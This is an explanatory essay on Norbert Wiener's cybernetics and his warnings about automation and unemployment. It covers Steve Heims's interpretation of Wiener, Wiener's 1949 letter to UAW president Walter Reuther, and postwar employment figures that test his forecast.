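# Steve J. Heims on Norbert Wiener's warnings about automation and labor

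## Who was Norbert Wiener, and how does Steve Heims explain him?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1919 and spent the rest of his career there. He founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. From the late 1940s he warned that automatic machines would displace workers, and by 1960 he was also warning that machines that could learn might act against their builders' purposes. Steve J. Heims, a physicist turned historian, centered his portrait of Wiener on Wiener's sense of responsibility for how his work was used. Later writers on Wiener draw on that portrait a good deal, though several of the scientists who reviewed it thought it unfair.

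### The anti-aircraft predictor

Wiener was famous as a child prodigy. His father Leo, a Harvard professor of Slavic languages, taught him at home, raged at his mistakes and publicized the results in newspapers and magazines. Wiener earned a degree in mathematics at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who tells the story in The New York Review of Books, traces Wiener's adult reputation to his work in pure mathematics on the "Wiener measure", which gave mathematicians a rigorous way to reason about whole families of irregular curves, such as the bomber paths that became important during the Second World War.

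In September 1940, with German aircraft over Britain, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* describes the problem he took on. Aircraft now flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The simplest method, extending the plane's course in a straight line, fails once the pilot starts to dodge. But he cannot dodge freely. Too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to change its position, and under fire he tends to do what he was trained to do. His recent path therefore holds some information about his next few seconds.

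Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict where a plane would be. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian Peter Galison, describes the procedure. Radar followed the plane, and the device formed a statistical description of its movements over the last several tens of seconds, then used that description to compute a future position. Each run began with an empty record, because data from one pilot did not predict another pilot very well. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach its target, but the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead.

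It never saw combat either. Dyson says this was because the army could not wait for the hardware and chose a less sophisticated system from Bell Laboratories. Galison says it was because the predictions did not reach far enough ahead, and both explanations could be true. The officials who saw it nevertheless found its short forecasts uncanny, and Wiener concluded that he had twice worked on a machine meant to "usurp a specifically human function", once in calculation and once in foresight.

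### Feedback and cybernetics

Wiener and Bigelow took from this work the concept of feedback, which means using information about the results of an action to correct the next one. The classic example is the governor of a steam engine, in which two weighted balls spin on a shaft turned by the engine. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. Nobody has to know the load in advance, because the engine's own speed controls the supply of steam. *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), the popular book that followed *Cybernetics*, defines feedback as control of a machine by "its actual performance rather than its expected performance".

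Wiener also explained how feedback can go wrong, using the example of a gun that turns sluggishly because its grease has frozen. A control element measures how far the gun lags behind its orders and gives it an extra push in proportion. If the push is too strong, the gun swings past its intended position, and the correction then throws it too far the other way. Suppose the gun is 10 degrees off and each push moves it by *k* times the remaining error, so that the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. If *k* is 0.5, the error shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5. If *k* is 2.5, the error goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5, growing with every correction. In this simplified case, the gun settles only if *k* is between 0 and 2.

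Wiener thought that living things also control themselves by feedback. A man reaching for a cigar does not choose which muscles to move. The remaining distance becomes a new signal to whichever muscles are lagging. In a higher kind of feedback, past experience changes a whole policy of behavior as well as single movements, and Wiener identified one form of this with learning. He named the entire field "cybernetics", from the Greek for "steersman". MIT Libraries (2011) quote his definition, "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal". The English word "governor" comes from the same root, and in the passage reproduced in documenta's *cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine*, Wiener credits James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors as the first significant paper on feedback.

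The worry about labor follows quite directly from this theory. If a job consists of reading an instrument, comparing the reading with a target and adjusting a valve, there is no reason in cybernetics why a machine could not do it. Wiener already counted the control apparatus of a chemical factory among the machines that had, in effect, sense organs.

### The open letter of January 1947

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki changed what Wiener was willing to do with his knowledge. A research scientist working on controlled missiles at a large aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written during the war for the National Defense Research Committee. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels".

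Wiener argued that although scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, the bombings had shown that doing so is "not a necessarily innocent act". In his view, the scientists who built the bomb had ended up putting unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it, and spreading knowledge of a weapon under the conditions of the time made its use practically certain. He concluded that a scientist must decide for himself whom to help. He admitted that his refusal was largely formal, since the company could get the paper from the government, which owned it. He promised not to publish anything that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He also opposed official secrecy, and thought that if wartime restrictions on talk among scientists continued in peacetime, they would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist".

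Wiener overstated part of his case when he wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would give no protection at home. A missile steered at an attacking bomber would do the job for which he had designed his predictor. Fenwick (1947), a Trotskyist writer, soon criticized him from the left, asking how anyone could condemn the killing of civilians by missile and condone the same carnage by area bombing. Fenwick also pointed out that scientists, including Einstein, had brought nuclear fission to the attention of the armed forces. The objection about area bombing is weak against Wiener's letter, which doesn't defend the practice. The point about fission is right and makes it hard to blame the military alone, but it doesn't weaken Wiener's conclusion, because scientists who started the bomb project have all the more reason to ask where their work is going.

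Wiener spent much of his remaining time on public warnings. One of the first was his 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers union.

### Heims and his Wiener

Heims was a German-born American physicist who took his doctorate at Stanford and did research in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics from which Wiener drew much of his outlook. According to *Heims, Steve J(oshua)*, a biographical entry, he worked as a research scientist in aeronautics in the 1950s, taught physics at Brandeis and Wayne State in the 1960s, and by 1970 was a visiting professor of the history and philosophy of science at Boston University. His first book, *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener*, appeared in 1980. Von Neumann was the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped create game theory and the modern computer and advised the American government on nuclear weapons. Heims's history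 of the postwar cybernetics conferences, *The Cybernetics Group*, followed in 1991.

Heims's double biography contrasts Wiener with von Neumann. *Their contrasting selves on opposite sides*, Robert Andersen's 1981 review in *Physics Today*, reports that Heims's central point about von Neumann was to link his taste for bureaucratic power to his mathematical drive for certainty from axioms. Wiener appears as the outsider who refused to go along. Over several years, Heims also asked mathematicians and scientists what they thought of Wiener's social concerns. Doug Hill, in Technology and Society, quotes the typical answer, which was that Wiener was a great mathematician and an eccentric, and that when he talked about the responsibility of scientists "I just couldn't take him seriously". Heims treats this as evidence about the profession, and it may be, but the answer Hill quotes is a composite,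 with no count of how many people held that view.

Heims explains his interpretation most clearly in his introduction to the 1989 reissue of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He begins with G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician who had been Wiener's mentor. In 1940 Hardy wrote that real mathematics was a "harmless and innocent occupation" and that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. Heims notes that physicists were then experimenting with converting matter into energy, which relativity permits, with a bomb in mind. Wiener called Hardy's attitude "pure escapism". He said that number theory had uses in electrical engineering, and that an effective mathematician was likely to change society whatever the state of his conscience. Wiener had worked on gunfire himself, so he could hardly claim that his work was harmless, and Heims thinks he chose to take responsibility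 instead.

Heims then claims that Wiener saw technologies less as applied science than as "applied social and moral philosophy". On this view, choosing a machine also means choosing how people will live and who will direct them, so one can judge the choice as one judges a policy. Where promoters start with what a new machine can do, Heims would therefore rather start with how it affects people's lives, or "still more pointedly: who reaps a benefit from it?" His example is David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), which documents how machinists lost the use of their skills as the machine-tool industry automated, and describes the politics that caused this. Wiener wanted engineers to estimate an invention's effects before they announced it. Heims thinks such inquiry documents what happens and educates the public, but that political and economic interests may still decide how firms and governments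 use the machine.

In Heims's account, Wiener avoided funds from agencies or corporations that might compromise his honesty, and he resigned from the National Academy of Sciences so that membership would not corrupt his position as an outsider. But he kept his chair at MIT, which was deeply involved in the partnership between government and science that he criticized, and Heims corrects himself on this point by saying that Wiener "tried to stay aloof". Wiener was independent in what he worked on and whose grants he took, but he relied on a salary from an institution that made other choices.

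### Where Heims parts from Wiener

Heims admired Wiener but had serious doubts about cybernetics. Wiener described people and societies in metaphors from engineering, which neglected subjective experience. Cybernetics treats feelings only as information useful for survival. Heims saw the results in cognitive science, which studies the mind as a processor of information and, in his judgment, works with a "highly impoverished model" of a human being. Without Wiener's humane social philosophy, cybernetics can serve a mechanical, dehumanizing or even militaristic outlook, and Heims thought this had already happened. Wiener feared that his inventions had helped to centralize power, and Heims agreed that Wiener's inventions and those of his colleagues had done so.

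Galison's history of the predictor supports Heims. The calculation was the same whether a plane rocked from side to side because of the pilot, a design fault or the wind. Wiener then treated the gunner on his own side the same way. In 1943 he and his colleagues defined purposeful behavior as behavior that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal, without mentioning mental states. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that this definition would count almost anything as purposeful, such as a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. Wiener held to his position and, according to Najafi and Galison, insisted that as objects of science "humans were no different from machines". His theory thus left out most of what makes the inhuman use of human beings inhuman, so his protest against that use had to come from his ethics, as Heims says.

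Heims also disagrees with Wiener about physics. Wiener saw life as a struggle to maintain small islands of order while the universe runs down, and he tended to regard positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself, as merely destructive. Heims cites later work by Ilya Prigogine's group in Belgium, which argued that systems far from equilibrium can move toward complex, stable patterns by themselves. If the group is right, order depends less on struggle than Wiener supposed.

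### The case against Heims

John McCarthy (1980), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, drafted a review of the double biography in October 1980. He reduces its thesis to the claim that Wiener was moral and von Neumann immoral in their attitudes to how science is used. He complains that Heims's style involves "loaded adjectives and other unfairness" and that Heims often assumes what he sets out to prove. For example, Heims ascribes Truman's decision to use the atomic bomb solely to a wish to intimidate the Soviet Union, and calls Eisenhower's atoms-for-peace proposals a "benign veneer", in both cases without argument. McCarthy also points out that the book's photographs end with two of deformed Japanese babies. He had a stake in the matter, since he also used the review to say that programming computers to reason had proved more fruitful than cybernetics, but his examples are specific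 and do not depend on that rivalry.

Rudolf Peierls, a theoretical physicist who had worked on the bomb, criticized the links Heims drew between mathematics and character. He reviewed the book in February 1982, and The New York Review of Books printed an exchange between the two men that May. Heims replied that a complete separation of thoughts from the thinker was "artificial and naive". He said the connections between a man's temperament and his theorems were more like those among the facets of a face in a Cubist painting than like cause and effect. He also denied that he was opposed to science, pointing out that he had devoted more than three chapters to a fond account of his subjects' mathematics. Peierls answered that he had no quarrel with looking for such connections, though they were hard to find. He objected to "the facile way in which Heims jumped to conclusions", some of which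 he considered superficial, some plain wrong and some unintelligible, and said that a conclusion that cannot be proved must at least be made plausible.

Peierls has the stronger argument about method. The Cubist comparison keeps Heims's account from being crudely deterministic, but it leaves no way to tell a real connection from an imagined one. Heims is more convincing when he says that a scientist who influences nuclear policy deserves the same scrutiny as any other political figure. Peierls agreed, and said he strongly opposed von Neumann's views on many questions.

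Even friendly readers thought Heims overdid the contrast between Wiener and von Neumann. Andersen highly recommended the book but faulted its "cloying raised-consciousness" and its neglect of how similar the two men were. Dyson, in The New York Review of Books, says that Heims set an evil genius against a good one, and cites documents as evidence against this picture. In November 1946 von Neumann sent Wiener a long, friendly letter about the brain and urged him to discuss it. That year Wiener recommended his collaborator Bigelow to build von Neumann's computer at Princeton.

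Most of these criticisms don't affect the warnings about automation. Whether Heims was fair to Truman or von Neumann has no bearing on what machines do to employment, and Peierls's complaint would matter only to someone who believed the warnings because of Wiener's character. Two of McCarthy's points do apply. He observes that Wiener expected automatic factories to replace most manual labor before 1970, which is an objection to Wiener as well as to Heims. He also objects that Heims assumes what needs proof, and Heims does this again in the 1989 introduction, where he calls Wiener's comments on technology and society "on the whole prophetic". Heims supports this with Wiener's prediction of the "communication revolution", which did arrive, but he does not check the forecast of mass unemployment.

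## What did Wiener ask the auto workers' union to do in 1949?

On August 13, 1949, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW), to warn him that factories without employees were coming and offer the union his help. Reuther had started out as a tool and die maker, a skilled worker who makes the tooling for factory machines, and had led the UAW since 1946. His union belonged to the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation that organized whole industries instead of single crafts. The UAW had more than a million members that summer, according to its newspaper, United Automobile Worker (1949). Many of them worked on the kind of assembly line that Wiener expected machines to take over.

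### Earlier approaches to the unions

Wiener had approached the labor movement before 1949. In the part of his introduction to *Cybernetics* reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he reports reaching "one or two persons high up in the CIO", who listened with intelligence and sympathy but could take the matter no further. Wiener blamed the way unions found their officials. They went straight from the hard life of a workman to an equally hard one as an administrator, so they knew all about wage disputes and shop conditions but had never had time to study the technical and economic questions on which the existence of labor might depend. People who had studied those questions seldom wanted a union career, and the unions had little interest in recruiting them.

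In his memoir, *I Am a Mathematician* (Wiener, 1956), Wiener describes two contacts in the mid-1940s: an intellectual adviser with little authority of his own and a high official of the typographers' union. Both were friendly, but he met "an absolute block" in getting his ideas to the members. Adamson's *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* reports that he warned the typographers' leader that machines would take over the trade within a generation, which they did.

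An approach from industry made him try again. Noble recounts in *Forces of Production* that Philip Alger of General Electric's industrial controls department visited Wiener in the spring of 1949 to ask for advice on servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to correct their own position. Alger also invited him to speak at the company's plant in Schenectady, New York. In May, Edward Lynch, also of General Electric, asked him to lecture to control engineers in Massachusetts. Wiener refused both men. In his letter to Reuther, he mentions only "one of the leading industrial corporations", which wanted to know whether to go into making control mechanisms, but this was very probably General Electric. Noble puts the failed union contacts after these visits, but that order can't be right, since Wiener had already written about such contacts in 1947.

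### The machine and the forecast

Wiener told Reuther he would have advised the company to build a system around a small, cheap, fast computer. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments would supply it with numerical readings, and its output would turn shafts that drove the machinery. Other instruments would feed the shafts' actual positions back to the computer, so it could correct any error without a worker watching.

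Fitting this apparatus to a particular factory required "taping," Wiener's word for programming, after the tape that carried a machine's instructions. He called this very skilled work. But the apparatus itself could be the same in every factory, so manufacturers could mass-produce it, and he therefore thought it would lead to the automatic automobile assembly line.

The car companies already had what they called automation, but it was much cruder. Ford executive Del Harder had coined the word in 1947. By October 1948, Noble reports, Ford's Automation Department had approved some 500 devices at a cost of $3 million, and expected them to raise production by 20 percent and eliminate 1,000 jobs. Most were fixed machines for handling parts or machining engine blocks, with almost no feedback and little use of computers. Reuther therefore knew about machines that took over lifting and moving. Wiener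 was asking him to consider the replacement of labor "on the level not of energy, but of judgment", which would also include the work of reading a gauge and deciding how to respond.

He guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years. If a war drew workers into the armed forces, industry would make a concentrated effort to replace them with machines, and large-scale unemployment might follow within two years. The gap between the two estimates makes sense because he had said in the introduction to *Cybernetics* that the automatic factory was delayed only by people's unwillingness to put as much engineering effort into it as they had put into wartime radar. But he gave Reuther no calculation for either figure. He also said that disaster would follow if the machines were "in the hands of the present industrial set-up".

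### Why refusing was not enough

When Wiener refused to help a missile maker in 1947, he thought refusing was a sufficient policy. For the automatic factory, he decided that "a negative attitude" would not be enough. If he advised the company, he would share responsibility for the unemployment that followed. If he turned the company down and kept quiet, somebody else would soon urge the same method on industry, because it was obvious and the ideas were "very much in the air". His silence would not help the workers, and he could still affect only who understood the ideas early enough to prepare for them.

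So he asked Reuther to take the threat seriously enough to form a policy, and suggested two. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to produce the machines, so that the profits went to an organization devoted to the benefit of labor. Or Reuther might favor "complete suppression" of the ideas. Wiener promised to back him loyally in either case and asked for no payment. He also offered to send the relevant chapters of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he expected to publish the next spring.

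If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would probably have to look for an industrial group with as liberal and honest a labor policy as possible and give it his ideas. He had little hope of this because he knew of no group that was both honest enough to be trusted and strong enough, economically and socially, to keep the results in its own hands. The same doubt applies to the union, which Wiener trusted but which owned no car factories.

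Wiener was right that others would supply the ideas. In November 1946 *Fortune* had published "Machines Without Men", by the Canadians Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown. In their proposed factory, instruments would gather information, computers would process it, and motors would act on it, with feedback to keep the motors accurate. A few technicians would work in central control booths, and nobody would work on the shop floor. Noble reports that the article inspired Lowell Holmes, an engineer in Schenectady, to work on the automatic control of machine tools. Holmes worked for General Electric, the company Wiener had turned away.

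### Could either option have worked?

Suppression could not have worked, as Wiener himself wrote in 1947: "We do not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments". He thought the most scientists could achieve that way was to leave the field to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. In his memoir, he compares the ideas to a bronco that he could not get off and so had to ride. By August 1949, *Cybernetics* had also been on sale for months. It is odd, then, that he offered Reuther the option of suppression. Perhaps he thought the decision belonged to labor and did not want to make it for them. A union could have delayed the use of the new machines by refusing to work with them in the plants it had organized, but Wiener does not suggest this in his letter.

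The union could at least have made the machines itself, but it would have needed engineers and capital, and it would have been selling employers equipment that put its own members out of work. The profit from making a machine is also much smaller than the saving from using it. Suppose the union sold a controller at a profit of $2,000 and the buyer used it to replace five workers who each earned $3,000 a year. The union would gain $2,000 once, and the five workers together would lose $15,000 a year until they found other jobs. To charge enough to make up for that, the union would have needed a monopoly, and Wiener had just explained why nobody could keep one.

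There is a better case for the proposal than the one Wiener made. There was more than one way to automate a machine tool, and the choice mattered to the people who ran it. Noble describes a method called record-playback, which two inventors pioneered at the end of the war and Holmes later took up at General Electric. A machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the tool's motions, and the machine then repeated them. Noble argues that managers disliked the method because the program came from the machinist's skill, and they wanted control of production to move off the shop floor. A union with a share in making the machines could have pushed for record-playback. It would still have lost jobs, since one good tape can replace a lot of repeated work, but its members would have kept some control over the jobs that remained.

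### Reuther's answer

Reuther replied four days later in a telegram, which Noble (1995) prints after the letter in *Progress without People*. He was "deeply interested", wanted to discuss the matter as soon as his current negotiations with Ford were over, and asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit. The negotiations were a real reason to wait, as Ford workers in Michigan had just cast a record strike vote. But the delay also fits Wiener's complaint that immediate disputes left union leaders little time for anything else.

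Wiener does not mention a trip to Detroit in his own account of their contact, and it is unclear whether he and Reuther met at that time. They continued to write to each other, and the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009), at Wayne State University, consist of one folder of copies of their letters on labor and automated manufacturing, dated 1949 to 1952. Noble quotes a letter Wiener sent Reuther on July 26, 1950, a month after the Korean War began. In 1949 Wiener had feared that war would speed up automation. Now he was worried about its political effects. He told Reuther that some businessmen and military men saw the war preparations as a chance to get rid of the unions for good, and that the trend could easily turn into fascism.

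In 1956 Wiener said he had been in "repeated communication" with Reuther, who had publicized his ideas in the union's journals. He credited Reuther and the men around him with the "union statesmanship" he had found lacking in his earlier contacts. But there is no sign that the UAW tried to make control machines or to suppress them. A paper quoted in the online essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes, rightly it seems, that his outreach never led to the coordinated planning he wanted.

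In the winter of 1949, without waiting for the union, Wiener spoke about the automatic factory to the Society for the Advancement of Management, where an executive of the office-machine company Remington Rand supported him. TIME's *Come the Revolution* describes him as guest of honor at one of the society's dinners in Manhattan, giving what the magazine called his "standard warning" that automatic factories might arrive too quickly. He had decided to publicize his ideas as widely as possible rather than entrust them to one liberal employer, and he later felt proud that his early efforts might have helped labor and management prepare together.

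Heims's 1989 introduction does not mention the exchange with Reuther. Noble relied on Heims's 1980 biography for Wiener's general outlook but took the letter itself from the MIT archives. Yet the letter supports Heims's portrait better than Wiener's refusal to help with missile research does, because here Wiener went beyond avoiding work he thought harmful and sought out someone with the power to do something about it.

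### The policy the UAW chose

The union accepted automation and bargained over the gains. Its 1948 contract with General Motors already linked wages to the cost of living and to rising productivity, so that members would earn more as the machines improved. The magazine Computers and Automation (April 1955) published a report on automation that the union had prepared for its conference on economics and collective bargaining. That year Ford agreed to pay into a fund that topped up state unemployment benefits for workers it laid off.

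Pay for people out of work mattered because higher wages help only those who still have jobs. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article in *Dissent*, observed that highly automated plants had so far needed radically less labor, and that maintenance workers made up a larger share of the remaining workforce. It quotes Reuther's defense of a program meant to secure a "stabilized reservoir of purchasing power" during the years of transition. Employers might listen to this argument because they needed people with enough money to buy their cars.

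TIME's *Automation* quotes Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, calling fears about automation "just plain silly" because the number of telephone operators had risen by 79 percent in the 1940s while dial phones were spreading. George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, was gloomier than the UAW. He told a convention in the early 1960s that automation was becoming "a curse to our society", according to TIME's *Smash the Machines*.

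The UAW's policy met Wiener's demand that labor prepare for automation and share in the profits. Critics on the shop floor and the radical left attacked it for leaving the choice of machines to management. They said a production worker who kept his job now had to work at the machine's speed, and it made no difference to him whether a foreman or a union steward enforced the pace.

Noble takes their side. He argues that union officials, left-wing politicians and intellectuals helped to keep workers subordinate by treating technical progress as inevitable, and he calls for open resistance. The classic objection comes from the economist David Ricardo, who said that workers who refuse machines lose all their jobs to competitors who accept them. Noble answers that modern firms bring in the machines and then move abroad anyway. His answer fits the 1990s better than the 1950s, but Ricardo's objection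 did not apply very strongly to the UAW either. The union had organized all three big American car makers, which then had little foreign competition, so it could have slowed the introduction of machines without losing the work to a rival. Cars would have been more expensive, and wages perhaps lower.

Bargaining also had a weakness, as the oil refineries showed. Like the UAW, the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers did not try to stop new technology, and asked for measures such as severance pay, retraining and shorter hours. But its power depended on strikes. Noble reports that when the union struck Shell in August 1962, the company's Houston refinery kept running at nearly full capacity, and the union had to accept the loss of 433 jobs. Supervisors could run a highly automated refinery by themselves. They could not yet run a car plant that way, so the UAW's strategy still worked for its members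 in the 1950s, but it depended on automation leaving enough workers for a strike to stop production.

The letter has since gained new readers in the labor movement. Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation*, from 2018, repeats the phrase "steal a march" and urges unions to spend some of their reserves on research and on devices that improve their members' work. The article wrongly says that no response from Reuther is on record, and it attributes to the letter a robot tax that Wiener did not propose there. But its main idea is that unions should influence the design of the machines, which is a more promising use of their money than trying to live off the profits. Its author asks why Airbus pays for university chairs in digital manufacturing while trade unions do not.

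## Why did Wiener expect mass unemployment, and what happened?

Wiener told Reuther roughly when to expect a crisis but gave him little of the reasoning. He explained it in chapter IX of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which starts with eighteenth-century clockmakers and ends with his prediction of a depression worse than that of the 1930s. Most of the chapter is about engineering, and the economics takes up little more than a page. Wiener admitted that the dates in particular were an economic matter on which he was not an expert.

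### From muscle to judgment

The first industrial revolution, as Wiener described it, replaced muscle. Steam engines took over the pumping of mines, a job that horses had done at best and slaves at worst, and he called this a great humanitarian step. But spinners and weavers, already badly off before the power loom, became worse off in the factories. Wiener blamed much of this on engineering. Early steam engines were cheaper to run on a large scale and could transmit power only through shafts, belts and pulleys, so owners had to crowd many light looms into one shed. The small electric motor later removed this need, but long after the workers had been harmed. By Wiener's time the bulldozer had left little work for a man with a pick and shovel, and nobody would pay for physical strength alone.

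The second industrial revolution would do the same to routine judgment. Its typical device was the vacuum tube, in which a small voltage controls a large current. Before the tube, equipment that regulated a powerful process usually had to handle a lot of power itself. With tubes, an engineer could build the pattern of decisions into a circuit that used almost no energy, then amplify its output enough to drive a steel-rolling mill. Factories already had some automatic machines, such as screw cutters, but designers had to invent each one separately. Computers, amplifiers and feedback together offered a general way to automate machines. Wiener says he told Vannevar Bush as early as 1940 that the automatic factory was coming.

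### What the automatic factory would cost

Wiener argued that computers could become cheap enough to control factories, despite the obvious objection that they were huge, delicate and expensive. The largest mathematical machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but much of that went into designing a new model every time. With a settled design, made in tens or twenties, each machine would probably cost no more than tens of thousands. A smaller machine, good enough to control a factory, would probably cost "no more than a few thousand dollars" in moderate production. Manufacturers could get the savings of mass production without selling thousands of complete machines, because every computer contained many copies of the same few parts.

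Taping, or programming, took a specialist. The factory needed most of his work only once, with some more when it changed its setup, so it could spread his cost over an enormous output. This is a large part of the machine's advantage over a worker, whose judgment an employer pays for every hour.

Canneries, paper mills and oil-cracking plants already used machines of roughly this kind, because their product flows continuously. Wiener expected the car assembly line to follow. The same computer could check samples for quality and take the cost accounts directly from the line, leaving clerks little to do except handle unusual correspondence. He concluded that the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor" and would spread to all work that required only low-level judgment.

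Wiener exempted from his prediction businesses too small to afford the equipment, and work so varied that almost every job would need a new program tape. He considered the corner grocery and the corner garage safe, but not the wholesale grocer or the car manufacturer. He thought farm laborers had some protection because they had to cover a lot of ground, handle a variety of crops and deal with the weather.

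### From slave labor to wages

Wiener wrote that an automatic machine, whether or not it has feelings, is "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that workers who compete with slave labor must accept its conditions. A slave owner pays only for upkeep, so a free worker competing for the same work cannot charge more than that upkeep. Likewise, a worker who competes with a machine cannot charge more than the machine costs.

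In an example with invented numbers, a factory employs five people to read gauges and adjust valves, at $3,000 a year each, or $15,000 in all. A control system costs $30,000, including instruments and taping, and lasts ten years. That is $3,000 a year, plus $2,000 a year for power and repairs. The owner can now get the same work for $5,000 a year, so the five can keep their jobs only by accepting $1,000 each. Once he has bought the system, the $30,000 is spent either way, so he will compare their wages only with the $2,000 a year it costs to run, and they would have to work for $400 each. The system has limited their wages to less than they can live on, so they leave or he dismisses them, and they become unemployed.

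Wiener had put this more harshly in 1949, in an essay called "The Machine Age". *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) recounts that *The New York Times* asked him what the ultimate machine age would be like, disliked his first draft and got a second one. An editor then wanted to combine the two, but Wiener was in Mexico without the first draft and gave up. The second draft lay in the MIT archives until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in December 2012.

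In the excerpts that Markoff published, Wiener says the new machines could reduce the value of a routine factory worker until he is "not worth hiring at any price". If factories went on valuing people as they did, this would mean "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He thought machines could do almost anything that people could do in a clear and intelligible way, but that nobody could yet say when it would pay to use them. That reservation was sensible, because the outcome in the example depends on prices. The essay also contains an early form of his other warning, that machines will carry out the orders people give them, even the wrong ones.

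The comparison with slavery is weaker than it looks, because a slave could do nearly any work that a free laborer could, while a control computer could do only certain tasks, such as reading a gauge. So the limit on wages applies only to the jobs machines can do. The five operators can look for other work, and the $10,000 a year that the owner saves will go into lower prices, new equipment or his own spending, all of which employ somebody. Mass unemployment would follow only if machines displaced people faster than other employers could hire them, or if total spending collapsed. Wiener did predict that displacement would be fast, with an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labor. He also thought the depression might ruin the industries that had automated, which would make sense if their customers had lost their wages, but he did not work this out.

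### The forecast in two editions

Wiener expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years to become established, barring "violent political changes or another great war". After a war with a major power like Russia, he thought the automatic age would be fully under way in less than five years. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He feared the transition, but allowed that in the long run the end of deadly dull jobs might be a good thing and give people leisure.

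At the management society's dinner where Wiener gave his warning, TIME reports, Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, agreed with him and estimated that intelligent machines would replace some 7.5 million workers in ten years. An executive of Remington Rand, whose UNIVAC computer could calculate the pay of 10,000 people in 40 minutes, disagreed. He said that people had always accepted new tools gradually, as the tools proved their worth.

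In his introduction to the reissue of Wiener's book, Heims compares the 1950 edition with the 1954 revision. In 1950 Wiener said he wanted to "warn against the dangers of a purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines, and called the book a protest against the inhuman use of human beings. He organized the 1954 edition around the influence of Willard Gibbs, the American physicist who helped bring statistics into physics. Heims finds the later book tidier, more philosophical and less political, and misses the bluntness of the first. He connects the change with the anti-Communist politics of 1954, the year of the hearings that branded the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a security risk. He thinks a publisher in that atmosphere would naturally prefer a book with less about the exploitation of technology for profit, and that Wiener was too busy with other projects to care much about the revision.

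This is less true of chapter IX than of the rest. A Brooklyn Daily Eagle article (1950), printed just before the first edition, quotes the forecasts of ten to twenty years and of five years after a war, as well as the "pleasant joke". All three remain in the 1954 edition, as does the charge that industrialists take all the profit they can and leave the public to deal with the consequences. But Wiener added a paragraph at the end, saying that he had attended two big meetings with managers since 1950, was delighted to find many of them aware of the social dangers, and no longer felt as thoroughly pessimistic. Heims attributes the milder tone to politics and publishing, but this paragraph suggests that Wiener's own opinion had softened too.

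### What happened to employment

The mass unemployment Wiener expected did not come. The figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1932 to date*. The 1933 row includes workers aged 14 and 15, while the later rows start at 16.

| Year | Unemployment rate | People employed (millions) | Employed in agriculture (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
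| 1933 | 24.9% | 38.8 | 10.1 |
| 1950 | 5.3% | 58.9 | 7.2 |
| 1953 | 2.9% | 61.2 | 6.3 |
| 1958 | 6.8% | 63.0 | 5.6 |
| 1960 | 5.5% | 65.8 | 5.5 |
| 1970 | 4.9% | 78.7 | 3.5 |

Between 1950 and 1970 the annual unemployment rate stayed between 2.9 and 6.8 percent and averaged about 4.7 percent. Counting Wiener's twenty years from the 1954 edition makes no difference, since the rate was below 6 percent in every year from 1971 to 1974. The share of adults working or looking for work rose from 59.2 percent in 1950 to 60.4 percent in 1970, so unemployment was not low because people had stopped looking for work. The highest annual rate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* (2012), which covers 1948 to 2011, is 9.7 percent, in 1982. Wiener's wartime forecast never had a proper test, because the United States fought in Korea and not against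 the Soviet Union. Unemployment fell during the Korean War, rose to 5.5 percent in 1954 and fell to 4.4 percent in 1955.

Jobs did collapse in farming, where employment fell by more than half in twenty years, although Wiener had thought farm laborers were partly protected. Employment outside agriculture grew by more than 23 million over the same period. Tractors and picking machines replaced muscle more than judgment, so this largely continued what Wiener called the first industrial revolution. It is still good evidence against the missing step in his argument, because an economy can lose half the jobs in a large industry without mass unemployment if other employers are hiring.

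The automatic factory itself was slow to arrive, and McCarthy suggests that Wiener did not see the problems of pattern matching and heuristics. Pattern matching means recognizing what kind of thing an object is, such as identifying a bolt that lies at an odd angle under grease. Heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good action without trying every possible one. Feedback alone does neither. It can correct the distance between a drill and a hole, but only after some other process has found the hole.

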